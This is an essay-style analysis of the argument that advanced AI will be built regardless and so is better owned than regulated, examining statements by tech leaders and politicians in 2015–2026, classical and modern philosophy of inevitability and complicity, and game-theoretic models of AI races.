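# The argument that AI will be built regardless, so it is better to own it than to be subject to it

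## The argument, its four premises and who has made it

The inevitability argument is a case against binding legal rules on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its proponents say that someone will build advanced AI whatever any one company or country decides, that AI will make better decisions than people do, and that governments cannot oversee it. They conclude that it is better to own the technology than to be subject to it. Parts of the argument appear in a founder's private email, a startup's manifesto, a newspaper editorial and a US president's posts. The argument became a political issue in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slowdown and President Donald Trump refused.

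Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies train and run these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and compute means both the chips and the computing time. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. Some people prefer to argue about a nearer milestone. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, described "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed.

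Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build more capable AI. In its full form, no people are involved. Amodei wrote that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and that one generation of models might build the next without human help within a year or two. If that happens, a small lead could grow quickly, which is one reason people in this debate care so much about who reaches that point first.

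Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever any one person, company or country does (the inevitability premise).
2. AI will make better decisions than people, officials included (the decision premise).
3. Governments lack the knowledge, staff, speed or reach to oversee frontier AI (the capacity premise).
4. Those who own advanced AI will fare better than those who do not (the ownership premise).
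5. So it is better to build and own advanced AI, without binding rules.

### What the premises have to mean

The inevitability and ownership premises are reasons to build AI, but not to reject binding rules, since a company can race to be first while obeying a strict law, as banks and drug makers do. The "without binding rules" part of the argument therefore depends on the decision and capacity premises, which proponents spell out least.

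Each premise also has a modest reading that many people would grant and a stronger reading that the conclusion needs. The modest reading of inevitability is that no single company can keep AI from ever existing. But a law on AI might aim for less than prevention, such as governing when a system arrives, who has tested it, or what its builder must disclose. The premise counts against such a law only if it means that rules would change none of this enough to matter, whether one government acts alone or several act together.

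"Better decisions" is similarly ambiguous. An AI might run a company very well and still be a poor judge of how much freedom AI should have. The argument works only if AI makes better decisions on the questions regulators would otherwise settle, as judged by the people who live with the results. And even if AI will make better decisions than officials in 2035, that doesn't justify leaving the models of 2026 without oversight.

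Engineers at AI companies know more about their technology than civil servants do, but this is true of most technical industries, so the capacity premise has to mean more than that. Governments can hire engineers, demand documents, or regulate something easier to see than a model, such as chips. The conclusion follows only if rules would still do more harm than having none. The argument also requires owners to keep both the gains and the control. If people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, known as loss of control, it is unclear what ownership gives the owner.

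### The argument in use

The earliest statement collected here is a private email that Sam Altman, then president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, sent to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was coming anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so people, and suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on the world's behalf while the staff earned startup-style pay. Musk replied two hours later that it was "Probably worth a conversation", and the two later co-founded OpenAI. The exchange came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

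Altman asserted the inevitability premise and a version of the ownership premise that named a rival. He did not draw the conclusion. He ended the email by promising that the project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

Eleven years later, in July 2026, Musk told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then spun out of OpenAI, and that all this had sped AI up, "which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI*. He drew the fatalist conclusion that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI", so one can be sad about it "or join the club". But his story supports at least as well the conclusion that the choices of a few people affect how soon AI arrives. If founding one organisation accelerated the whole field, then at most AI's eventual arrival is inevitable.

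Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate entire jobs, has stated the inevitability premise bluntly. In *The future of AI is already written*, published in October 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compared humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can at most delay with barriers. They rejected the popular image of a ship's captain choosing a course. Their view is a form of technological determinism, which holds that technology develops along a path that human choices barely alter. They supported it with historical evidence of simultaneous inventions and failed bans, and with an economic argument about replacing workers. Cleaners with better vacuums are still needed for every room, they argued, whereas a thousand robots that work by themselves can clean a thousand rooms with no workers at all. Because replacement scales in this way and assistance does not, they expected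 replacement to win in virtually every job. They concluded that the only choice left is whether to "hasten this technological revolution ourselves, or to wait for others to initiate ...", and advertised for software engineers below the final paragraph.

Barnett and colleagues conceded more than their title suggests. They wrote that delaying a transformative technology or regulating its use "may be possible", but they think humanity cannot give it up altogether. They therefore needed a separate argument against delay, which was that full automation would bring so much abundance and medical progress that sooner is better. Musk argued similarly in July 2026. He said that he couldn't stop AI if he wanted to, and that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. The case for hurrying rests mainly on this claim about benefits.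 It gives people a reason to hurry even if AI is not inevitable, and someone who doubts it could agree with Mechanize that full automation is inevitable and still want it to come slowly.

Clear statements of the decision premise are rarer, and they tend to concern executives. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would at some point run a major company better "than any executive, certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). He thought early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. In the Economist interview, Musk made a broader prediction that in about five years there "really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps be human.

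Neither of them said that AI should take over from officials. The founder of the software firm Typemock came closer in a TechRadar article. *AI for President?* described democracies stuck in gridlock and short-term incentives, with leaders' decisions drifting away from facts, and suggested that a machine could be fairer, steadier and more "evidence-driven" than any of the people serving alongside it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota see why that idea attracts people but resist it. They wrote that "algocracy" (rule by algorithm) becomes more appealing with every month that democracies stay dysfunctional while AI improves. They want AI to help people govern themselves, with people still making the decisions.

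The Las Vegas Review-Journal asserted the capacity premise in a September 2026 editorial, which the Times Leader reprinted. The editors were responding to AI executives who had just called for a slowdown and, in Amodei's case, for more government regulation. They found it "doubtful a handful of government bureaucrats even understand" the models well, but gave this claim one sentence and offered no evidence for it. Most of the editorial concerned regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. The editors expected industry-approved controls to give today's top companies "quasi-permanent status" and perhaps a shield from liability when their AI agents do damage. They compared the companies to a Nevada power utility defending its monopoly.

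Capture is a different complaint from incapacity, because a regulator could fully understand frontier models and still write rules that suit the largest developers. Someone who fears capture may want a more independent or better-informed regulator, but someone who accepts the capacity premise can't ask for either remedy. The editors added that stopping American innovation "won't hinder China's ambitions", which applies the inevitability premise to a single country.

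Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk asked the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September 2026 he repeated the slogan in capitals on his Truth Social network, in posts that Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* quotes at length, and described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" that pleases only China. The slogan is the ownership premise in its simplest form. The premise's strength depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first to build a technology is than those who come second. Trump treated that advantage as total and gave no argument for it.

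Trump took the opposite view from the Review-Journal on government capacity. He wrote that the United States already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" and that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart president", a remark Chitwood (2026) used in the headline *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed*. So Trump objects to new rules because he prefers one person's discretion, not because he thinks the state is too weak to enforce them. He also doesn't seem to think AI is inevitable, at least in America, since his warning "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" implies that it could be stopped.

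### A company, a country and an investor

The meaning of "better us than them" depends on who is speaking. When a company makes the argument, "them" is a rival firm, and owning AI means building it first. Altman's email is one example. Musk gave another in August 2026 at his first staff meeting with Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. Landymore (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, writes in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* that Musk told the staff AI will inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX's AI division must therefore build it before others do.

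Landymore objected that the second half does not follow from the first, because if nobody will be able to control the system, it is unclear why it matters who builds it. One possible answer is that the first builder might shape the system's goals before losing control of it. But that answer depends on one builder being more careful or better-intentioned than the next. Landymore found no coherent claim of that kind in Musk's remarks, though he noted that Anthropic does make one. Without some such difference between builders, it is hard to see why anyone outside the winning company should care who wins.

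When a country makes the argument, the rival is nearly always China. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, wrote that Trump sees AI as a geopolitical contest with China and minimal regulation as the way for the United States to stay ahead. Trump never defined winning, but Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, described two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can own the ecosystem that everyone else builds on by producing the leading open-weight model (one that anyone may download and modify). Leavy thinks Amodei's proposals, which include inspectors inside the labs and tests before release, threaten both. He also thinks China already leads on open-weight models, and cited three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen.

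Unlike a company, a government writes the law. When American officials say that AI will come regardless, they can only mean that it will come from abroad, because they partly control what happens in American data centres. The country version of the argument therefore depends on what China would do and how long a lead lasts. Musk doubts that a lead lasts. He told The Economist that there is a "good chance" of Chinese firms becoming the leaders at some point, and that China is closer than most people realise to making its own advanced chips.

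The individual's version rests on a forecast about work rather than on a rival. If Barnett and colleagues are right that machines will take over virtually all human jobs, wages will disappear and people without property will have to live on what others choose to give them. On this view, it is better to be an owner than a displaced worker. Altman told the Delhi audience that "It'll be very hard to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs AI models. Amodei raised a political version of the worry. He wrote that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population, and that the social contract may stop working if ordinary people lose that leverage. He proposed large economic interventions by government and a revival of philanthropy among those whom AI makes rich, but did not advise ordinary people to buy shares.

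Musk's forecasts are hard to reconcile with this version of the argument. He expects money to become meaningless within ten years and says governments should simply "issue people cheques". If he is right, the monetary value of AI shares will become meaningless too. Yet he holds more than 80 per cent of the voting shares in SpaceX and defends that control as a way to keep the company focused on Mars. He wants ownership for the power to make decisions, and a small investor's shares carry almost none of that power.

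The premise that AI will be built regardless is most believable when an individual investor states it, since no one person's savings determine whether anybody builds AI. But the investor's small influence also means that the premise doesn't support the conclusion. An investor can buy shares in AI companies and also vote for a candidate who wants to license those companies, which at worst could lower the share price.

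### Accepting a premise without the conclusion

None of these texts contains all four premises. The full argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people have made, often for different purposes.

Musk comes nearest to holding the whole argument. In a single interview he said that he cannot stop AI, that it will outdo people at nearly everything, and that he has joined those building it. But Fortune reported that he also wants the leading companies to review one another's models before release, with government acting only if a company fails to deal with a security problem that others have flagged. He would include Chinese labs and have warnings go to both Washington and Beijing. The state is only a last resort in this plan, but it must still be able to act, so it would be wrong to credit Musk with the capacity premise in full. Altman is further from the full argument. MIT Sloan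 Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* reports that he called for a global body to coordinate AI governance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, in the same Delhi speech in which he predicted an AI better than any chief executive.

Amodei argues for the inevitability premise at length, then uses it to argue for rules. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the invention of the transistor because the recipe for it is so simple. He argued that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement that would stop them. He concluded that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable".

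But he also wrote that for the danger of AI systems acting against human interests "the only solution is legislation". He reasoned that some companies are careless, that the worst can endanger everyone however well the best behave, and that commercial pressure makes it harder each year to be careful. Voluntary restraint achieves little if a less careful firm will replace any firm that holds back, so a rule has to bind them all. Abroad, he would deny autocracies the chips they need, to give democracies a few years' lead that they could "spend" on building more carefully. He granted that regulation often backfires and wanted to begin with laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices. By September he had gone further and was asking for pacing, a deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

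Not everyone sees this as a real departure from the inevitability argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (cited here as Zvi) read the January essay as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless, while ruling out most of what might be done about it. This fairly describes half of Amodei's position. He keeps the premises that support a company's decision to build AI but rejects the one that supports governments staying out.

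Martin Wolf, a Financial Times columnist, is more pessimistic about governments but still wants them to act. In a June 2026 column, which The Irish Times ran as *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, he concluded that AI is definitely dangerous, that the world should certainly try to regulate it, and that "in all probability, the attempt will fail". He also objected to handing decisions to machines, however good the decisions, because a chief executive who commits a crime can go to prison and he sees no equivalent for an AI.

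Someone can consistently expect a policy to fail and still want to try it, provided that trying does little damage. Leavy and the Review-Journal's editors think trying would do a lot of damage, because America would slow down and China would not. Wolf addresses that worry by proposing an AI disarmament treaty between the two countries. He took his diagnosis from the historian Niall Ferguson, who argues that the US government lets its own companies race largely because of the race with China, so an agreement with China would have to come before any control of the companies at home.

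## Does the conclusion follow if AI is inevitable? Logic and ethics

Even if AI is inevitable, the advice to build it, own it and not wait for rules does not follow without a further step in the argument. Greek philosophers debated a very similar step more than two thousand years ago.

### The lazy argument

According to the lazy argument (*argos logos* in Greek), there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill. You are fated either to recover or not to, and calling a doctor can't change which. Cicero wrote in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC) that anyone who followed this argument would do nothing all their life. He added that the argument doesn't need fate, because it can start from the claim that the sentence "you will recover" has always been true.

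Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher, believed in fate but rejected the argument. Fate might fix the day of Socrates's death whatever Socrates does, but it can't fix that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, or that Milo will compete at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such outcomes "confatal" because they are fated together with the acts that bring them about. Recovery from an illness can be confatal too. It may be fated both that you call the doctor and that you get better as a result, in which case the call isn't pointless.

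Advanced AI is confatal in this sense because it won't arrive unless people raise the money, build the data centres and train the models. That remains true even if they are certain to do so. What happens after AI arrives also depends on what people do. If AI turns out well, one reason may be that legislators required tests and companies ran them. Someone who calls such rules pointless because AI is coming anyway is making the patient's mistake.

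Proponents have a better version of the argument, in which Barnett and colleagues appeal to substitutes rather than fate. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If either man had given up, the world would still have had telephones. Whatever Bell did alone, the telephone was as certain as the day of Socrates's death. This version depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if you did not. Replaceability differs from person to person, and Bell's does not show what would have happened if he, Gray and everyone else had held back together.

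The lazy argument concludes that the patient should do nothing, whereas the inevitability argument concludes that people should build AI. But if one person's resistance can't affect whether AI arrives, that person's help can't either. To justify joining, proponents have to point to something that isn't inevitable and that joining can change. This could be who builds AI first, how soon, how carefully, or who gets rich, but a law could change each of those things too.

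Carneades, a later critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus's reply too hasty. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, then nothing is in our power, but some things are in our power, so fate can't govern everything. A thoroughgoing technological determinist has a similar problem. If nobody can steer humanity's course, then legislators can't steer it any more than inventors can, and any law they pass was as inevitable as AI. It would then be as pointless to advise people to join in building AI as to advise them to resist it.

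### "Eventually", "soon" and "in this form"

People who call AI "inevitable" usually don't say by when. The programmer Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, objected that the word then covers the entire future, in which almost anything will happen. A person might grant that humans won't be the dominant intelligence a million years from now, and then conclude that we may as well build superintelligence today. Borretti compared this to reasoning that since I'm going to die someday, it might as well be today. He suggested replacing "inevitable" with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. A proponent then has to say, for example, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task) will arrive within five years whatever anyone does. Borretti thinks that is false, because very few companies can advance the most capable AI and each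 needs a great deal of money to do it.

A person can think AI is inevitable and still expect it to take decades. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay with two others, expected AI to need about thirty more years to do everything people can do remotely. By November 2026 he had moved to Google DeepMind and his median date for full automation was 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI research would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put it above 50 per cent.

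A man who co-wrote that the future of AI is already written gives even odds that full automation is at least thirteen years away, and the United States will hold three presidential elections before then. His forecast has also moved by about fifteen years in less than two years. It is reasonable for a forecaster to revise an estimate, but a change that large suggests that when full automation will happen is much less settled than whether it will happen.

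A median date also differs from a date by which AI must arrive. Erdil's 2040 presumably accounts for the laws and treaties he expects, and it would be later if he expected a strict treaty, so nobody can use such a forecast to show that a treaty would have no effect. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause, which seems to be an objection to the timing. By Patel's account, he and Kokotajlo agreed that civilisation needs a plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is needed for superintelligence to go well.

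Barnett and colleagues claimed not only that AI will arrive, but that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and in roughly the same way, whatever it chooses. Luke Drago disputed the claim about order in *Technocalvinism*, an autumn 2025 reply to their essay. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users. He granted that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution, but saw no reason why tools for cyberattack must come before tools for cyberdefence. People can choose to develop the protective technology first, a strategy known as differential technological development. For AI, he would put money and talent into systems that assist workers and into very capable tools for narrow fields such as biology.

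Borretti argued that the trends people cite to show that superintelligence is inevitable could equally be used to predict that humans will enhance themselves or upload their minds. These futures exclude one another, so the trends can't establish that any one of them will happen.

Mechanize argues that replacing workers scales better than assisting them, but this favours replacement only in the long run. Mechanize expects AI to assist workers in the short run, and Drago thinks the form AI takes in that period could affect what comes later, because ordinary people can still pay for tools that keep them employed. He admits he can't guarantee his alternative will work.

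### "If I don't, someone else will"

Many people who join the race say that if they don't do it, someone else will. This reason doesn't depend on a theory of history. The philosopher Bernard Williams presented its best-known test in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more zeal. If only outcomes count, George should accept, since his family would benefit and weapons research would go more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He argued that a theory that holds George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own actions leaves no room for George's deepest commitments, and so attacks his integrity.

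The argument for joining is stronger in George's case than in most AI cases, because he would slow the work down by taking the job. A company that joins a race to lead it has to go faster than its rivals.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover discussed a similar weapons scientist. He noticed that the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway is also available to a contract killer or a person running a gas chamber at Belsen, and few of us would accept it from them. Yet he found the excuse hard to refute for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

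Glover thought the obvious retort, "What if everyone did the same?", fails. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that we have to describe the scientist's act fully to judge it fairly. We should then ask what would happen if every qualified biologist took such a job *whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it*, and the answer is that nothing would change. If we leave other people's behaviour out of the description, following the test can also lead to disaster. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because it would be good if everyone did, and its enemies might then destroy it.

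This counts in favour of AI companies that refuse to pause alone, and of Amodei's conclusion that a rule has to bind all of them.

Glover thought the decision's side effects offered a more promising answer to the scientist. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover conceded that these effects don't always make refusal the better choice. A scientist with a large family, no other prospects and no influence on anyone might still do better to accept.

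That concession creates a practical danger. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, people who learn that an act sometimes makes no difference will use the idea to rationalise terrible behaviour. One response is to keep the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. The inevitability argument, by contrast, is made publicly, and its loudest proponents include founders and investors who profit if others accept it. They are badly placed to notice when it doesn't apply to them.

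An engineer might say instead that one person among thousands contributes too little to matter. Glover answered this with a story, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013). A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each eats one villager's lunch. The next week they have qualms about this, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit leaves "pleased to have done no harm", but the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it. By this reasoning, if a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each is responsible for about nine hours of that.

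Kagan (2011) described a harder kind of case, in which enough people acting together do damage, yet no single act seems to change the outcome, whatever the others do. A common response is to consider the expected effect of each act. For example, a company may order a new data centre only when demand passes some level. One extra customer will almost certainly not trigger the order, but a customer who does causes a whole data centre to be built, so the expected effect of each purchase need not be small.

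The claim that someone else would step in still has force when it is true. If another bandit is waiting to replace anyone who stays at home, staying at home saves no beans. But replacement is seldom perfect. When an employer's first choice refuses, the employer hires the next best candidate, perhaps later and at higher pay, and the effect of the refusal is the difference between the two hires. Drago argued that this difference is large at the top of the AI industry, and cited reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and raised the offer by half after the researcher refused. If Kokotajlo is right that AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027, even researchers like that will soon be replaceable.

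An ordinary engineer is easy to replace, a leading company is harder to replace, and a country is harder still. Borretti points out that only America and China are in the AI race, and that no third country is ready to take over if one of them slows down. The excuse that someone else would build AI anyway is therefore weakest for the governments that would write the binding rules the inevitability argument opposes.

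### When joining lowers the risk

The best argument for joining is that a more careful builder should take the place of a less careful one. A careful company in the lead can set standards, share its safety methods and speak to governments with authority. There is some evidence for the claim about authority. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of the major Western AI companies, including chief scientists and co-founders, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Outsiders had called for slowdowns for years, but a request from the people doing the work is harder to dismiss as uninformed. The request may still not outweigh what the same people did to speed up the race.

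Even if AI is inevitable, joining the race to build it could lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending on how much your entry speeds up the race. Suppose a rival is going to build advanced AI that carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster, while yours would carry 10 per cent. If you enter, you have a 0.3 probability of finishing first, and only the first system matters. If your entry changed nothing else, it would cut the total risk from 15 per cent to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 = 13.5 per cent. But if it also sped up the race, and the haste added 3 percentage points of risk to both systems, the total would rise to 0.3 × 13 + 0.7 × 18 = 16.5 per cent.

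Entry lowers the risk only if the pressure it creates adds less than 1.5 points, which is your chance of leading (0.3) multiplied by your safety advantage (5 points). If the pressure adds 3 points, you need a better than 60 per cent chance of leading. If you have overestimated your advantage and your system is only 2 points safer than your rival's, the limit falls to 0.6 points. But if your entry also produces safety methods that take 2 points off both systems, the total risk under the original figures falls to 14.5 per cent, which makes joining the right choice.

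Rules can go into the same sum.

| Invented case | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| You stay out | 15% |
| You enter, with 3 points of added pressure | 16.5% |
| You enter, and a rule takes 3 points off both systems | 13.5% |
| You enter, and a rule takes 3 points off yours alone but cuts your chance of leading to 0.1 | 17.2% |
| You stay out, and a rule takes 3 points off your rival's system | 12% |

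Somebody builds advanced AI in every row, so the inevitability premise always holds, yet the risk ranges from 12 to 17.2 per cent. The premise alone is not a reason to join, to stay out or to reject rules. But the rule that binds only one side makes things worse, which is the serious objection to acting alone.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, made that objection in the comments on an essay by Nate Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He argued that if America slows down without a lasting agreement, China catches up, and a closer race leaves both sides less time for safety when it matters most. Shulman supports giving governments the power to restrain AI companies, and international agreements on using that power, but he opposes a unilateral pause.

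Another commenter, Larks, replied that a pause by one country could also give the other a commanding lead and so more time, remove its reason to hurry, or slow it down directly if it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. Shulman thought the first two less likely and saw some truth in the third. But he expected the gap to close anyway, with most of the slowing coming early, when it does the least good. They disagreed about how China would react, which we can't predict from a theory of inevitability, and neither had measurements to settle it.

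Matthew Barnett, the first author of the Mechanize essay, rejected the idea that AI development is a race everyone would privately like to leave. He argued in the same comments that a disaster big enough to cause extinction would kill the builders too, and that the benefits of AI would spread widely, so each company's own interest already includes much of society's. In his view, companies press ahead because they think the risk is worth taking, and others disagree with them about the facts.

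This argument has a gap, because a founder weighs the risk to their own life and fortune and counts the other eight billion people only if they care about them. But if Barnett is right, companies build AI because they think the gamble is a good one, and they can't excuse it by saying that someone else would build it anyway. People who would share the consequences can then reasonably ask for a say in the decision.

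### Beliefs that bring about what they predict

How replaceable anyone is depends on what other people will do, which depends partly on what they believe. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) traced the idea that AI is bound to transform society back through several decades of futurist writing. One source of the idea is Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would bring such advantages that people would do anything to build them first. Fisher and Severini concluded that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

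An executive who feels sure that a rival will build AGI buys more chips. The rival sees the purchase and buys more too. Investors follow, and an official who sees all this money decides that no law could stop AGI. Glover described similar spirals in elections and in currency markets, where falling confidence in a currency drives away buyers, which lowers confidence further. Altman's 2015 email fits the pattern, since his belief that nobody could stop AI helped to create a company that, by Musk's account, sped up its development.

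A self-fulfilling belief is still true. A depositor who expects a run on the bank is right to withdraw, and an AI company that expects its rivals to race may also be right to race. But changing people's expectations can prevent what they expect. Deposit insurance stopped most bank runs by giving depositors a reason to expect that their money was safe. An agreement that each side could verify might likewise stop an AI race, because it would give each side a reason to expect the other to hold back, which optimism about cooperation would not.

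It is harder to say how much of the race comes from belief and how much from profit. Fisher and Severini's history of ideas doesn't measure how much belief adds to investment. If AI is profitable at every step, companies will build it even if they have no opinion about whether it is inevitable, which is roughly what Mechanize expects. Drago's examples suggest that belief mattered more in the early years. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and he writes that most people inside the company didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Profit is probably a stronger motive now that the sums are so large.

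Fisher and Severini also thought that confidence in AGI relied on something close to faith in technology. That criticism looks weaker after nearly two years of rapid progress, during which even a cautious forecaster like Erdil has moved his predicted date much closer. But their point about competition still holds, because a belief can drive competition just as strongly when it is well founded.

Borretti argued that people who treat superintelligence as certain, including many who work on AI safety, stop considering whether to prevent it. In his view, they look for a narrow path to a good result because disaster is the only alternative they can see. Borretti is convinced that superintelligence would end in ruin, which many of those researchers would dispute. Still, someone who thinks prevention has even a 10 per cent chance of success has a reason to work on it that they would not have if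 they thought it impossible.

### Recruiting for the inevitable

Drago thought the job advertisement below Mechanize's essay revealed the essay's real purpose. If you believe your cause is inevitable, he wrote, you don't need to do anything to bring it about. He compared the company to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to start one, and to Calvin, who taught that God had already chosen the saved but still preached to convert people. In his view, Mechanize needs talented engineers, so it needs them to think they have no real alternative.

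This objection fails logically, because Mechanize can consistently believe that full automation is inevitable and still recruit people to build it. As Chrysippus argued, an outcome can be inevitable and still depend on what people do. A Calvinist, for example, can hold that God saves people by means of sermons. People can also work to bring an inevitable outcome about sooner, as a Marxist might who is certain of the revolution but wants it this decade rather than next century. Mechanize can give this second reason, since it thinks the benefits of full automation make each year gained worthwhile. Its interest in hiring doesn't make its claim false, just as Drago's interest in attracting people to rival products doesn't make his false.

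Drago also objected that the company's way of thinking excuses people from blame, and likened "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". That is a fair answer to someone who thinks the work is harmful and does it anyway, but it doesn't apply to Barnett and colleagues, who think the work is good and don't ask to be excused.

But if a few more engineers can bring full automation forward, as the essay replies, then engineers who refuse to work on it, or laws that slow the work, can delay it. The essay leaves open only one choice, whether to hurry. That choice is a large one because, according to the essay, it affects when billions of people get new medicines, and the answer depends on whether hurrying is good.

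A rough calculation shows how much risk haste could justify. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, bringing it forward by a year would save about 60 million lives. Raising the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would kill 80 million people in expectation, even without counting future generations. Mechanize could answer that building AI a year sooner adds much less than a percentage point of risk, or that AI would also relieve a great deal of suffering. Either answer might be right, but the claim that AI is inevitable doesn't support either of them.

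## Models of AI races and an experiment with human players

How much a country should hurry depends on what its rivals will do, and its rivals face the same question. Game theorists analyse such choices mathematically by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, so two rational governments could race towards superintelligence even though both would prefer that they both stop. In most of the models, racing is one of several equilibria, though people who say nobody can stop the race often assume it is the only one. Which equilibrium applies depends on a few quantities that people estimate very differently.

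### An early model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published in a journal in 2016, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking more care slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

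Suppose the maximum capability is 1, enmity is at its highest (*e* = 1), and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity between the two teams is halved, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

In this model, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two hostile teams can see each other's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race. But the teams in the model have no agreement to keep, so the result doesn't show what would happen if rivals could check whether each was keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

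Enmity in this model measures how bad losing would be compared with a disaster. Governments that would much rather come second than see humanity die out have low enmity, and the model predicts that they will take more care. At the highest enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

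In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Many people think the AI race has this structure. A philosophy teacher's 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal on superintelligence would be unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. Hunter Ash argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is no guide to the AI race. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but if safety advocates are right, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of disaster was "well north of 50%".

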